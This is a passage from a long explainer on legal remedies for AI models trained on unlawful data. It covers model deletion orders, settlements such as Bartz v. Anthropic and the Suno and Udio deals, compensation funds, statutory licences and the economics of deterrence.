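On these analogies, a developer has a good case for keeping its model, though it would still have to pay, if the unlawful data was a small and not especially valuable part of the training data, the developer had no reason to doubt that it could use that data, retraining would be extremely expensive, and the model is unlikely to do the claimant much further harm. A developer that ignored the photographer's robots.txt file would find it harder to argue that it had no reason for doubt.

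The comparison with buildings is imperfect. A surveyor can measure how far a wall crosses a boundary, and a builder can sometimes take down just that part. The photographer's influence is spread across the model's weights, so it is harder to measure or remove. A model may also encroach on millions of people at once, rather than a few neighbours.

### Two contrasting models

Everalbum built its face-recognition model largely on photos from users it had deceived. By contrast, the developer of a general language model might buy a dataset, check it with reasonable care and later learn that it contained some unlawfully copied text.

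| Question for the court | Face-recognition model | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the value came from unlawful data? | Probably most of it | Very little |
| Did the developer know? | Yes | No |
| What harm would continue? | The company would keep profiting from a tool built on the users' faces | The model might occasionally reproduce a passage |
| Would a milder order work? | Probably not, because the tool depends on the photos | Probably, such as an output filter |
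| Who else would lose? | Some business customers | A great many businesses and individuals |
| Is deletion proportionate? | Yes | No |

Although Everalbum also used public datasets, Wilf-Townsend argues that much of its models' commercial value probably came from users' photos, because competitors could use the public datasets too. The company later built successful technology with other pictures, so the users' photos were evidently replaceable. This hardly counts against deletion, because it means the order harmed the company less.

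Deleting the language model could be proportionate on different facts. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion might be justified if a developer had infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data. Deletion could also be proportionate if the unlawful text included someone's medical history and no filter could reliably stop the model from revealing it. Even if the text had contributed almost nothing to the model's value, the harm to that person would be serious and ongoing.

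A court could also let the developer keep running the model for a set period, such as a year, while it trains a replacement without the unlawful text, and then require it to delete the old weights. The developer would still pay for retraining, but its customers would not lose their service immediately. This would suit a case about unpaid copying, where the claimant can tolerate a delay, much better than one about medical records.

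Wilf-Townsend is less sure how to treat open-weight models. A deletion order can't remove other people's copies, which weakens the case for issuing one. But the developer made the harm worse by releasing the weights, and it seems unfair for it to benefit from that.

### Does deletion address the harm?

Christina Lee, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in her forthcoming article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the FTC has been using "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics". This is a different criticism, and it would matter even if courts could value data perfectly. Kaminski's review for Jotwell also covers Lee's article.

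Deleting a whole model can be a response to unlawful training data, in which case it is meant to take away the developer's gains. It can also be a response to the harm a model does in use, which makes it closer to a product recall. A recall depends on whether the product has a dangerous defect that keeps appearing in normal use, even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong.

The Rite Aid case shows the problem with applying a remedy for one kind of harm to another. The FTC objected mainly to how the pharmacy chain used face recognition, but its order required the company to delete models derived from shoppers' photos and videos. Rite Aid had obtained its face recognition system from other companies, so the deletion requirement may not have covered the model that falsely matched shoppers. The FTC also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which probably did more to protect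 shoppers.

Lee also argues that deletion often penalizes the wrong people, because different companies may collect the data, train the model and build products with it. Suppose a data broker deceives people into handing over their photos and sells them to a developer, and a hospital and a bank build services on the resulting model. Deletion would cost the developer its model and disrupt the hospital and the bank, while the broker would keep the money from the sale. In the OkCupid case, by contrast, the FTC's order bound the company that had supplied the photos but not the one that had trained a model on them.

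Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great. But she points out that recalls of other products come in degrees, from warning labels and minor repairs to an end to production and refunds for buyers. The EU's AI Act likewise lets authorities order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed alternatives to deletion, including bans on particular uses, further fine-tuning and machine unlearning. They also discussed training-data attribution, which tries to estimate how much particular training items influenced an output.

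Many of these alternatives, including unlearning, are also unreliable. The harm to other businesses is a strong argument against sudden deletion, but a weaker one against deletion with notice. A company that only gives the model written instructions could probably switch to a competing model fairly quickly. One that has fine-tuned the model on its own records would have to repeat that work and might need several months.

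### Private demands for destruction

By February 2024, copyright owners had filed 16 lawsuits against generative AI developers in the United States, and four explicitly asked for models to be destroyed, according to Samuelson. *The New York Times* made the broadest request, covering any language model that incorporates its articles, although it had sued only OpenAI and Microsoft. Samuelson called the threat to those two companies very real, but noted that a court could refuse because of the lawful material in the training data, the money invested in the models or the effect on the public.

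*Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) gave the *Times* lawsuit as an example of a case where deletion was likely to be disproportionate. A Local News Matters commentary called an order to destroy ChatGPT "extremely unlikely", because OpenAI could retrain its models without the newspaper's articles or add software guardrails.

The court has not yet considered the demand for destruction. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the *Times* case is now part of a group of about a dozen lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, the parties asked him to rule without a trial on whether the training was fair use. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside organisations and individuals. If he finds that the training was fair use, the demand for destruction will lose most of its basis. If not, he or a later court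 would still have to apply the tests for an injunction and for Section 503(b).

The publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In judging proportionality, their claims therefore look very different from one blogger's, though the number of works doesn't show how much those works contributed to the models.

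The other figure favours OpenAI. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that, in a brief of 23 October, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. If that rate is right, it supports the view that a filter could deal with most of the remaining copying. However, the count comes from one side's expert and depends on what that expert treated as verbatim. Even at that rate, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 such outputs. The publishers also complain that OpenAI's products compete with their work, which a chatbot can do without copying a sentence.

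Thomson Reuters also asked the court to order a model destroyed in its lawsuit against ROSS Intelligence. Samuelson expected that case to show within a year how receptive courts would be to such requests, but it has taken much longer. The appeals court's ruling of September 2026 concerned whether the use was lawful, not what should happen to the model. The ROSS lawsuit may be a better case for deletion than the *Times* lawsuit, because ROSS built a specialised legal tool with material from the competitor it hoped to replace.

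The music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic gives a rough idea of how courts may treat requests milder than deletion. After the two sides had agreed on filters for song lyrics, the publishers still wanted a preliminary injunction over training. A federal judge in California refused it on 25 March 2025 because they had not shown irreparable harm, according to *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, a note from the law firm FBM. The publishers had not yet proved infringement, and a court might be more willing to act after a final judgment. But the refusal is discouraging for anyone who hopes for deletion, because an order about future training is much less drastic than destroying a model.

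### Retirement by agreement

A claimant who wins a deletion order doesn't have to enforce it. Wilf-Townsend points out that if the model is worth more to the developer than deleting it is worth to the claimant, the developer can pay the claimant to give up the order. He considers this fair when most of the model's value came from the claimant's data. A regulator can't properly make the same deal, because it would be selling permission to keep profiting from a violation and wouldn't know how much the victims valued deletion.

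The two sides can also agree to retire a model before a court rules. In June 2024, the major record labels sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written descriptions, for training on their recordings. When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, the companies announced a new service for 2026, with models trained on licensed music. Udio's existing service would stay open during the transition, but users would no longer be able to download their songs.

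Warner settled with both companies the following month. Under the Suno deal, the company was to launch licensed models in 2026 and deprecate its existing ones at that point. Deprecating a model means withdrawing it from service, not necessarily deleting it. The companies did not announce that Suno or Udio would destroy the old weights. A developer that keeps the weights could still use a retired model internally, for instance to generate training data for its successor.

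The labels still obtained a commitment to stop offering the old models once the new ones are ready, which prospective exclusion alone doesn't provide. The developers could keep their customers while they switched models. A stricter agreement would also set a fixed withdrawal date, require the developer to destroy the weights, forbid it to train successors on the old model's outputs, and let an auditor check compliance.

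Few people who opt out late could negotiate such terms. The labels controlled enormous catalogues, had already sued and could offer the licences the new models needed. An independent musician whose songs were in the same training data took no part in the negotiations, though she also benefits if the old model goes out of service. The photographer, with 300 pictures, would have almost no bargaining power on her own.

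## Paying people for past use

Compensation is the only remedy that leaves the developer's dataset, model and outputs unchanged. A compensation fund divides a pool of money among people whose data a developer used. Its designers must decide who pays in, who qualifies and how to divide the money. A single developer might pay to settle a lawsuit, or a law might make every developer contribute. The fund might accept everyone whose work was in the dataset, or only people who had registered their copyright. A photographer with 300 pictures in the dataset might get the same sum for each, or a sum that depends on how much the pictures improved the model.

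A strict test of who qualifies for a compensation fund leaves more money for each person who passes and makes the fund cheaper to run. But it excludes people whose work the developer used in the same way.

### How Anthropic came to pay $1.5 billion

The largest copyright settlement in US history came from a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and the writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed against Anthropic in August 2024. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the company had downloaded more than seven million books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two online collections of pirated books. It had also bought and scanned millions of printed books.

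In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library was not. He then let the three writers represent the owners of nearly half a million works in a class action.

That exposed Anthropic to very large statutory damages, which US law sets per work without requiring proof of loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,460 works, the total would be about $362 million at the lowest normal rate and about $72 billion at the highest wilful rate. With a trial due in December 2025, Anthropic agreed in August to pay $1.5 billion.

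The price therefore reflects what both sides might have lost at trial, not what the books contributed to Claude. It also depended heavily on Alsup's decision to treat the downloads separately from the training. In a similar case, another judge treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of training, which he found to be fair use. The authors in that case are still suing, now claiming that Meta also uploaded parts of the books to other people while downloading them, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026).

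Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

### Which books qualified

To qualify for payment, a book had to be in the versions of the two pirate libraries that Anthropic downloaded, and it needed an ISBN or ASIN (the identifying numbers that booksellers and Amazon use). Its copyright owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

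These conditions produced a list of 482,460 works, a small fraction of the seven million downloaded copies, although that figure includes duplicates. The registration conditions exist because an owner who registers too late can't claim statutory damages. A novelist whose publisher never registered her book received nothing, even if Anthropic downloaded it on the same day as the listed works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* quotes an author who lost payments on three books this way. Her publisher had registered two others and was due half the money for those.

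Foreign owners could claim if they had registered in the United States, but fewer of them register there. The photographer would not have qualified in any case, because the fund covers only books.

The administrators sent notices to 594,945 possible owners, and owners eventually claimed 449,731 works, about 93% of those on the list. Writer Beware cites some estimates that fewer than 10% of eligible people take part in an average class action. Publishers probably account for much of the difference, because the administrators initially had contact details for 97% of the publishers but only 66% of the authors, and a single publisher could claim thousands of titles.

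### What each book earned

The court approved equal payments per work, so a bestseller earns the same as a little-read monograph. Unclaimed money went to the owners who did claim, not back to Anthropic. The table shows how the amount per work changes with the deductions and the number of works.

| Calculation | Money available | Works | Amount per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fund, all listed works | $1.5 billion | 482,460 | $3,109 |
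| After lawyers' fees | $1.398 billion | 482,460 | $2,899 |
| After all deductions | $1.378 billion | 482,460 | $2,855 |
| After all deductions, claimed works only | $1.378 billion | 449,731 | $3,063 |
| First payment | $991 million | 449,731 | $2,204 |

The first four rows leave out interest, which will raise the final amount slightly. If owners had claimed only a tenth of the listed works, each would have received more than $28,000.

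The lawyers representing the class first asked for $300 million in fees, then for $187.5 million. The judge thought even the lower figure would be a windfall. She awarded $101.56 million, which was 3.75 times the value of their time at their normal hourly rates (about $27.1 million). The cut from $187.5 million came to about $191 per claimed work. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the lawyers still earned about $2,953 an hour. The judge also reduced the extra payments to the three writers who brought the case, from $50,000 each to $15,000.

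Anthropic is paying the owners in instalments. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the owners' lawyers filed in September, put the first payment at $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the money started to arrive in the week of 23 November. Anthropic's last $450 million is due by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event if that comes sooner. According to Faisal, the company's stock market listing on 19 November moved the deadline up to about 19 December 2026.

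### Authors and their publishers

If a publisher still holds the rights to a book, the payment is split equally by default between the publisher and the authors. A $3,000 payment for a university press book with three authors would give the press $1,500 and each author $500. Authors whose rights have returned to them can keep the full payment. Educational books have no default split, so their rights holders have to claim percentages based on their contracts.

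Many authors resent the equal split because they consider themselves the main victims of the piracy. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, could expect about $21 million at $1,500 a title. Some publishers have given up their share. Faisal reports that Wizards of the Coast, which owns about 400 of the listed *Dungeons & Dragons* books outright, is passing about $1.2 million to the books' writers.

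The Anthropic copyright settlement planned to leave books out of the first round of payments if their owners disagreed, according to its website. Owners who can't agree can take the dispute to a court-appointed special master, whose decisions nobody can appeal. In October, the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, which is not a party to the case, complained to the judge that the dispute process was confusing, full of bugs and tilted toward publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026).

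These disputes would also affect other funds. Even after a developer agrees to pay for a work, somebody has to find everyone with rights in it and decide what each is owed. That is easier for books than for most online material, because publishers keep contracts.

### What the settlement left in place

The owners gave up only their claims about Anthropic's copying and use of the listed books before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over Claude's outputs, including past ones, and over anything Anthropic did from that date onward. The settlement doesn't license any future training or release claims about books that are not on the list.

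Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It doesn't have to delete, retrain or alter any model. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that no part of either library was "in the training corpus of any of its commercially released large language models".

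If that is accurate, destroying a model over the pirated files would have made little sense. But the statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic used only internally. It also doesn't rule out that Claude learned from the same books, since Anthropic could have trained on copies it bought and scanned. Paying an author may therefore leave what Claude learned from her novel unchanged.

Anthropic paid $3,000 a book for obtaining and keeping unlawful copies, and it says it trained no commercial model on them. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that bought one copy of each book would have owed these authors nothing, so $3,000 is not the market price of training on a book. Faisal calls it the first court-recognised value for the copyright in AI training data, but this misreads a settlement about piracy.

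### Objections and appeals

Class members and people outside the class sent the court 54 objections and comments. Many thought $3,000 was far too low when the law allowed up to $150,000. The judge replied that the owners might have lost at trial, and that a higher court might have struck down a verdict of many billions. Others wanted the fund to cover unregistered books. The judge rejected these objections too, partly because the owners of unlisted books had lost nothing and could still sue.

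Some objectors wanted more than money. One asked the court to delete Anthropic's AI models, others proposed licensing schemes, and another wanted Claude to name its sources. The judge held that these requests went beyond what this settlement could provide. She did not decide whether a court could order any of them after a trial.

No member of the class appealed in time. One objector, Stacy Werner, posted a request to appeal on 25 August, six days after the deadline, and the owners' lawyers told the court it could refuse her request. Two groups of law firms left out of the fee award filed valid appeals, but these concern only the fees, so they did not delay the settlement's effective date.

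Some authors remain dissatisfied for reasons that no appeal about fees could address. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some describe the payment as small compensation for a large and continuing threat from generative AI. Anthropic told the Associated Press that the case was a landmark because of Alsup's ruling that training on books is fair use (*Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books*, Associated Press, 2026).

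### Authors who left the settlement

Owners who preferred to sue separately had until 9 February 2026 to opt out of the settlement. The court received 350 valid requests by then, covering 1,802 works. If one co-owner opted out, the work was excluded for all of its owners, so an author could lose a guaranteed payment because a publisher decided to sue.

The judge refused most late requests to leave but accepted two, from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells. Castells had never received a notice and was only a week late. Esquivel had suffered a stroke and could not read the notice, which was not in Spanish. The judge refused a request from an entertainment lawyer who had been sent three notices and applied almost five months late.

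Leaving the settlement also has risks. Anthropic argues that the claims of 102 authors who left and sued are too late, as PayAuthors reports in *Anthropic's reply* (2026), and that the settlement had already released the claims over eight of their works. In another case, authors who left have agreed to private mediation with Anthropic by 14 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026). They may get more than $3,000 a book or nothing, and they will wait longer either way.

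### Contributor funds

A company that already has contracts with its contributors can pay them without a lawsuit. Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, supplied pictures to OpenAI for training and announced a fund for its contributors in October 2022. When Shutterstock licenses a dataset, it pays part of the revenue into the fund and divides that money among contributors according to how much of each one's work the dataset contains.

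Shutterstock can run such a fund cheaply because it already knows who supplied each picture and how to pay them. The fund also covered some past training, because OpenAI had used Shutterstock's pictures before the announcement. But contributors who compared their early payments reported receiving less than one US cent per picture. At that rate, the photographer's whole portfolio would have earned her under $3.

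The company decides what share of its revenue goes into the fund, and contributors have little power to negotiate. They can refuse to have their work in future datasets, but this doesn't remove it from models that customers have already trained. The fund also can't help someone whose pictures a developer copied from her own website.

### Shares in Clearview AI

Clearview AI built a face recognition service from billions of photographs it copied from the web. People whose faces were in its database sued under privacy laws, including an Illinois law that allows damages for each violation. The possible damages were far more than the company could have paid.

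The two sides therefore agreed to give claimants a stake in Clearview, and a federal judge in Illinois approved the settlement in March 2025. The 23% stake was worth about $52 million when the company was valued at $225 million. Claimants would be paid if Clearview sold shares to the public, merged or was liquidated. Alternatively, someone acting for the class could demand 17% of Clearview's revenue over a set period, or sell the stake.

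If a million people claimed, a $52 million stake would be worth $52 each before lawyers' fees. Its value could rise, but only if Clearview does well. Clearview profits from keeping faces in its database, including those of claimants who want theirs removed. A group of state attorneys general objected that the settlement did not stop the conduct people had complained about and gave the victims a financial interest in the company's success.

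A stake still has an advantage over a fixed sum if the developer has a valuable model but no cash. A share of future revenue would let the photographer benefit for as long as the model sold, though she would also share the risk that it never makes a profit.

### Statutory licences and levies

A statutory licence lets companies use protected work without permission, as long as they pay. Many European countries have a related scheme for private copying. Manufacturers and importers pay a levy on devices and storage media. Collecting societies distribute the money to artists and publishers, without anyone having to prove that a particular buyer copied a particular song.

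In December 2025, a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any protected work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their models to a central body, at rates set by a government-appointed committee. Organisations representing different kinds of work would then distribute the money.

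The committee proposed that developers should also pay if they were already earning money from models trained on protected work. The licence would then cover past training, making it unusually relevant to people who opt out after training. A charge on current revenue is also easier to apply to an old model than a charge per copy, because it doesn't require a record of what the developer copied years ago. But a developer that had already withdrawn its model might owe nothing. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, disagreed with the committee and favoured an exception that would let developers train without paying unless owners opted out. The committee's proposal would require a change to India's copyright law.

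The European Parliament, by contrast, passed a resolution in March 2026 calling for fair payment for the use of protected work in generative AI. It asked the European Commission to examine whether developers should also pay for past use, and it rejected a general licence that would let them train on everything for a flat fee. The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can propose the necessary EU law, so it gives Europeans whose work is already in a model no right to payment.

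*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa et al., 2024) measures what protected text adds to a model. Researchers working with the National Library of Norway trained Norwegian language models on different combinations of text. Adding books and newspapers generally improved the models, but fiction appeared to make them worse. The researchers suggest that such experiments could help in designing a compensation scheme. The study did not itself entitle anyone to payment for past or future training.

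Given the result for fiction, a scheme that pays people according to how much they improve a model might pay Norwegian novelists nothing, even though the developer copied their books like everyone else's. Many of them would reasonably say they were owed money for the copying, whether or not it improved the model. The tests may also have missed what fiction contributes, such as the ability to write a good story.

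### Fees set by a court

Courts can also set a price after refusing to stop an infringement. In *Paice v. Toyota*, a jury found that Toyota's hybrid cars infringed a patent. The trial court refused to ban their sale and instead set a continuing royalty of $25 per car. In 2007 the appeals court accepted that judges may do this in some cases, but sent the decision back because the trial judge had not explained how he reached $25.

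A judge who thought deleting an AI model would be disproportionate could similarly let the developer keep it and order a fee for each year the model stays in service. This would address a weakness of a single payment, which costs the developer the same whether it withdraws the model next month or sells it for another five years.

A royalty on an AI model would be harder to calculate than the patent royalty on Toyota's cars. Toyota sold a definite number of vehicles, and each contained the patented technology. An AI developer might answer billions of requests a year, and a photographer's pictures would be relevant to very few of them. The photographer would also have to win her case first. Court-set fees therefore suit large claimants, such as record labels and newspapers, much better than individuals.

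### Three ways to divide a pool

Suppose a developer trained a model on a million articles from three publishers. Two are news archives, with 600,000 and 300,000 articles about the same events, and the third is a medical journal with 100,000. Training on either news archive adds $6 million to the model's value, and adding the other contributes nothing more. The journal adds $6 million whatever else is in the dataset. The developer agrees to pay the publishers a tenth of the $12 million total gain, so they have $1.2 million to divide.

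With equal shares, each publisher gets $400,000. With shares by volume, each gets $1.20 per article. The Shapley value, the average gain from adding one contributor, can be written as a formula:

Shapley value of i = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(earlier contributors and i) − v(earlier contributors)]

Here n is the number of contributors, n! is the number of possible orders, v is the value of a model trained on a given group's data, and the sum covers all the orders. Three publishers have six possible orders. The first archive adds $6 million in the three orders where it comes before the second and nothing in the other three, so its average is $3 million. The second archive has the same average, and the journal's is $6 million, so the journal gets half of the pool and each archive gets a quarter.

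| Publisher | Articles | Equal shares | By volume | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First news archive | 600,000 | $400,000 | $720,000 | $300,000 |
| Second news archive | 300,000 | $400,000 | $360,000 | $300,000 |
| Medical journal | 100,000 | $400,000 | $120,000 | $600,000 |

The example is invented, but Fan and colleagues likewise found a more consistent benefit from medical pages than from news pages.

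Each method can be exploited. If a fund pays equal amounts per work, an owner gains by registering one long book as three short ones. Payment by volume rewards people for publishing a lot of text, however poor. A Shapley division would pay a site that had copied a news archive as much as the archive itself, because a model learns the same things from either. A fund would have to work out who owned the material before it measured anyone's contribution.

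The photographer would also struggle to check a Shapley value, which developers can only approximate for a large dataset. She could count her 300 pictures herself, but would have to trust the developer's estimate of what they added to the model. Equal shares ignore large differences in value, but they may be the better choice for a settlement that hundreds of thousands of people have to accept. A few publishers negotiating over specialised archives have more reason to pay for careful measurements.

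### Why funds for the open web pay little

Suppose a developer put $1.5 billion, the amount Anthropic paid, into a fund for everyone whose web pages the developer had used. If the dataset contained 10 billion pages, each page would earn 15 cents. If the photographer showed each of her pictures on a separate page, she would get $45 in all. To pay $3,000 a page, the developer would need $30 trillion.

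Finding and paying people would use up much of the money. The administrators of the *Bartz* settlement can draw on a reserve of $18.22 million, or about $40 for each claimed work. That is a small part of a $3,000 payment but about 270 times a payment of 15 cents for a single page. Software could greatly reduce the cost per page, but many pages have no named author, and others contain work by several people. If the fund also set a minimum payment of $10, anyone with 66 pages or fewer would get nothing.

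A fund can pay each person more by accepting fewer people. If only 1% of the pages qualified, the payment would rise to $15 a page, and the photographer would receive $4,500 if all of hers qualified. This is largely how the *Bartz* settlement reached $3,000. But on the open web, a registration requirement would mostly exclude bloggers, amateur photographers and people who posted on forums, few of whom have registered a copyright.

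A fund could instead give the money to organisations for photographers or writers, which might spend it on grants, legal help or training. This would avoid sending out millions of tiny payments, but the person who objected might receive nothing herself. She also might not belong to the organisation or agree with how it spends the money.

### The objection that payment is a forced sale

In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, nobody may take something unless its owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, someone may take it and pay a price set by a court or another official body. Critics of compensation funds object that these funds replace a property rule with a liability rule. The photographer owned her pictures and could have refused to sell, but the fund lets the developer have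 what it wanted at a price she never accepted.

The usual reply is that payment doesn't cause the loss of control, because the developer has already used the pictures and refusing the money won't take them out of the model. Many people also object to training only when they aren't paid for it. A developer that needs millions of works can't bargain separately with every owner, so requiring individual agreement might leave most owners with no offer.

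This reply is much stronger for past use than for future use. The *Bartz* settlement pays for past copying and lets owners sue over anything Anthropic does later. Owners who disliked the price could leave the settlement, though they needed time and money to bring their own case. In 2011, a court rejected a proposed settlement over Google's scanning of books, partly because it would also have released future claims, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*.

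India's proposed licence comes closest to a forced sale, because owners could not refuse even future training. Its supporters can answer that every owner would have a right to payment, including those who could never afford to sue. That could be a fair exchange for a photographer who mainly wants an income from her work, but one who doesn't want AI trained on her pictures at any price would lose the right to refuse.

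Money is an even poorer substitute when the complaint is about privacy. The insurance claimant in the CNIL's example should receive payment for the harm already done in addition to a measure that keeps his details out of the model's outputs. The photographer could accept money for last year's copying and still keep her pictures out of next year's model, as long as the payment terms don't treat her claim as consent.

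## How each remedy changes what developers do

A remedy against one developer can also change what others do. If a company loses heavily for using data unlawfully, its competitors have more reason to get permission before training. A weak or badly designed remedy may encourage them to train first and pay later, discard records of where their data came from, or avoid useful data. Economists have modelled some of these choices, but there is little direct evidence of how developers respond.

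### When breaking the rule pays

A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of a sanction × size of the sanction > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer can either license some works for $100 million or copy them without permission. If it expects a one-in-five chance of a sanction, the sanction has to exceed $500 million for copying to cost more than licensing on average. If it expects a one-in-a-hundred chance, the sanction has to exceed $10 billion.

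The milder remedies cost developers far less. A developer that has to leave the works out of its next model loses only their future use, and an output filter costs little to run. Even an order to retrain at a cost of $100 million means an expected loss of only $20 million if the chance of receiving the order is one in five.

Wilf-Townsend points out that deleting only the dataset is also a weak deterrent. Companies usually collect data to use it, so a company that keeps the trained model keeps much of what it gained and can use that model to help train the next one. FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter thought that making companies delete the model as well should send them a clear message that illicit data collection is "not worth it."

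A fine could in principle deter a company just as well if it were so large that the company would rather delete its model than pay. But Wilf-Townsend sees no particular reason to expect damages under existing law to reach that level. In privacy cases, courts often hesitate to put a dollar value on the loss, so they may award nothing, regardless of what the company gained. In *Bartz*, by contrast, Anthropic faced statutory damages of about $362 million to $72 billion for the same downloads, a range that also didn't depend on what the company gained.

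### How delay weakens deletion

Deletion costs a developer only what the model is still worth. If a model loses half its value each year, it is worth about 6% of its original value after four years. The table uses this rate of decline for a model that was worth $1 billion when new, and whose developer gained $100 million by copying and faced a one-in-five chance of a sanction.

| Sanction | Loss if it happens | Average loss | Exceeds the $100 million gain? |
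|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion at once | $1 billion | $200 million | Yes |
| Deletion after one year | $500 million | $100 million | No, only equals it |
| Deletion after two years | $250 million | $50 million | No |
| Deletion after four years | $62.5 million | $12.5 million | No |
| Payment of $600 million after four years | $600 million | $120 million | Yes |

Deletion after four years would deter this developer only if the model were worth more than $8 billion when new. Clarifai deleted its models more than eleven years after it received the OkCupid photos. At the same rate of decline, the models would have kept about 0.05% of their value.

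The halving rate is only an illustration. A leading chatbot may lose value faster, and a specialised tool with few competitors more slowly. A deletion order that also covered successor models would take away more value.

A money award doesn't have to shrink as the model ages. Delay still helps the developer somewhat, because the developer can invest the money in the meantime. If it earns 10% a year, a $600 million payment due in four years costs it about $410 million today, which would no longer be enough to deter it. A court can correct for this by adding interest, but it can't do much if the developer has gone bankrupt by then.

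### Hold-up by a single owner

Deletion and payment also affect bargaining differently. Calabresi and Melamed distinguished property rules, which give a person the right to stop a use, from liability rules, which give only a right to be paid for it.

The right to stop a use becomes much more powerful after training. Suppose 1,000 owners each contribute $1 million to the value of a $1 billion model, and retraining would cost $100 million. Before training, the developer would pay an owner at most $1 million, because it could leave that owner's works out. After training, an owner who could force the developer to retrain could demand up to $100 million, which economists call hold-up. Even if 999 owners had settled for $1 million each, the last could still demand that much.

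Wilf-Townsend's example of the blogger and OpenAI illustrates this danger, which is so far theoretical. No court has ordered the deletion of a large general-purpose model over one person's data, and because many settlements are private, outsiders can't easily tell how much the threat of deletion has influenced them.

The prospect of hold-up also gives developers a reason to get permission before training. This works well for a record label's catalogue but badly for billions of web pages, because a developer can't find all their owners. For web pages, a strict right to stop the use might lead a cautious developer to abandon the data and a reckless one to use it anyway.

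People who object together may have more influence over the model itself. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) studies what happens when people coordinate their deletion requests or adapt them strategically. In its computer vision experiments, requests designed using methods for valuing data could significantly alter a model's behaviour. A group that withdrew carefully chosen pictures could therefore have more bargaining power than the same number of people acting independently. But this depends on the developer actually removing the data, which is rarely possible with a large existing model.

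### Training first and paying later

A liability rule prevents hold-up, but it can make asking permission pointless. If a licence costs $100 million and a court would later award the same sum, a developer with a one-in-five chance of having to pay would pay $20 million on average if it didn't ask. The award would have to be more than five times the licence fee to deter the developer.

Even so, Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that training first and paying later can be the best rule for society. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes that a developer can't negotiate with the owners of all the works it needs, and that nobody knows in advance how much any owner will lose. Owners lose money through "leakage", when users get a work's content from the AI product instead of buying the original.

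Gans compares three rules. With no copyright protection, the developer trains on everything for free. With full protection, damages are so high that it uses none of the works. Under the third rule, it trains on everything and later pays lost profits to every owner whose loss exceeds a set threshold.

Let ρ be the average probability of leakage, and let γ measure how strongly creators' works reduce the cost of making a good AI product. With some simple assumptions about costs and demand, having no protection is better than full protection if

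γ > ρ² / (2(1 − ρ))

γ has to exceed only 0.025 if leakage averages 20%, but 1.6 if it averages 80%. Free training is therefore much harder to justify if AI products often replace the originals.

The pay-later rule avoids much of this conflict. The developer can use everything, and creators still have a reason to produce good work because they will be compensated for large losses. Gans finds that, with a low threshold, this rule gives the highest expected social welfare of the three, provided the damages don't bankrupt the developer.

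However, the result depends on every eligible owner collecting full compensation. If owners had similar losses and only one in five collected, the developer would pay for only a fifth of the harm, and creators would have much less protection. The rule also covers only lost sales, so the photographer would get nothing if she lost none but objected to the training itself.

The assumption that nobody can negotiate doesn't always hold either. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans found that for small AI models, where creators and developers can negotiate, copyright protection gives better results than no protection. Developers of large models have since signed many licences, though mostly with organisations that control large collections.

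### What economic models predict about licences and opt-outs

A firm right to refuse may still leave creators underpaid. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which creators can withhold their work and agree on a sale with an AI firm. But the firm faces so little competition as a buyer that it can pay less than creators would need to put in the socially best amount of effort.

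The most original creators lose the most relative to that ideal, because the firm prefers representative data. Dai and colleagues call this the "originality penalty". They also predict that as AI improves, people will rely on it more and produce more uniform work, which will make later models worse even if the firm keeps buying new human work.

One proposal is for an intermediary to negotiate for all the creators and divide the money according to their contributions. This restores the best outcome in the proposal's economic model, where everyone is assumed to have full information, including about creators' effort. A real collecting society, however, would have to estimate each person's contribution.

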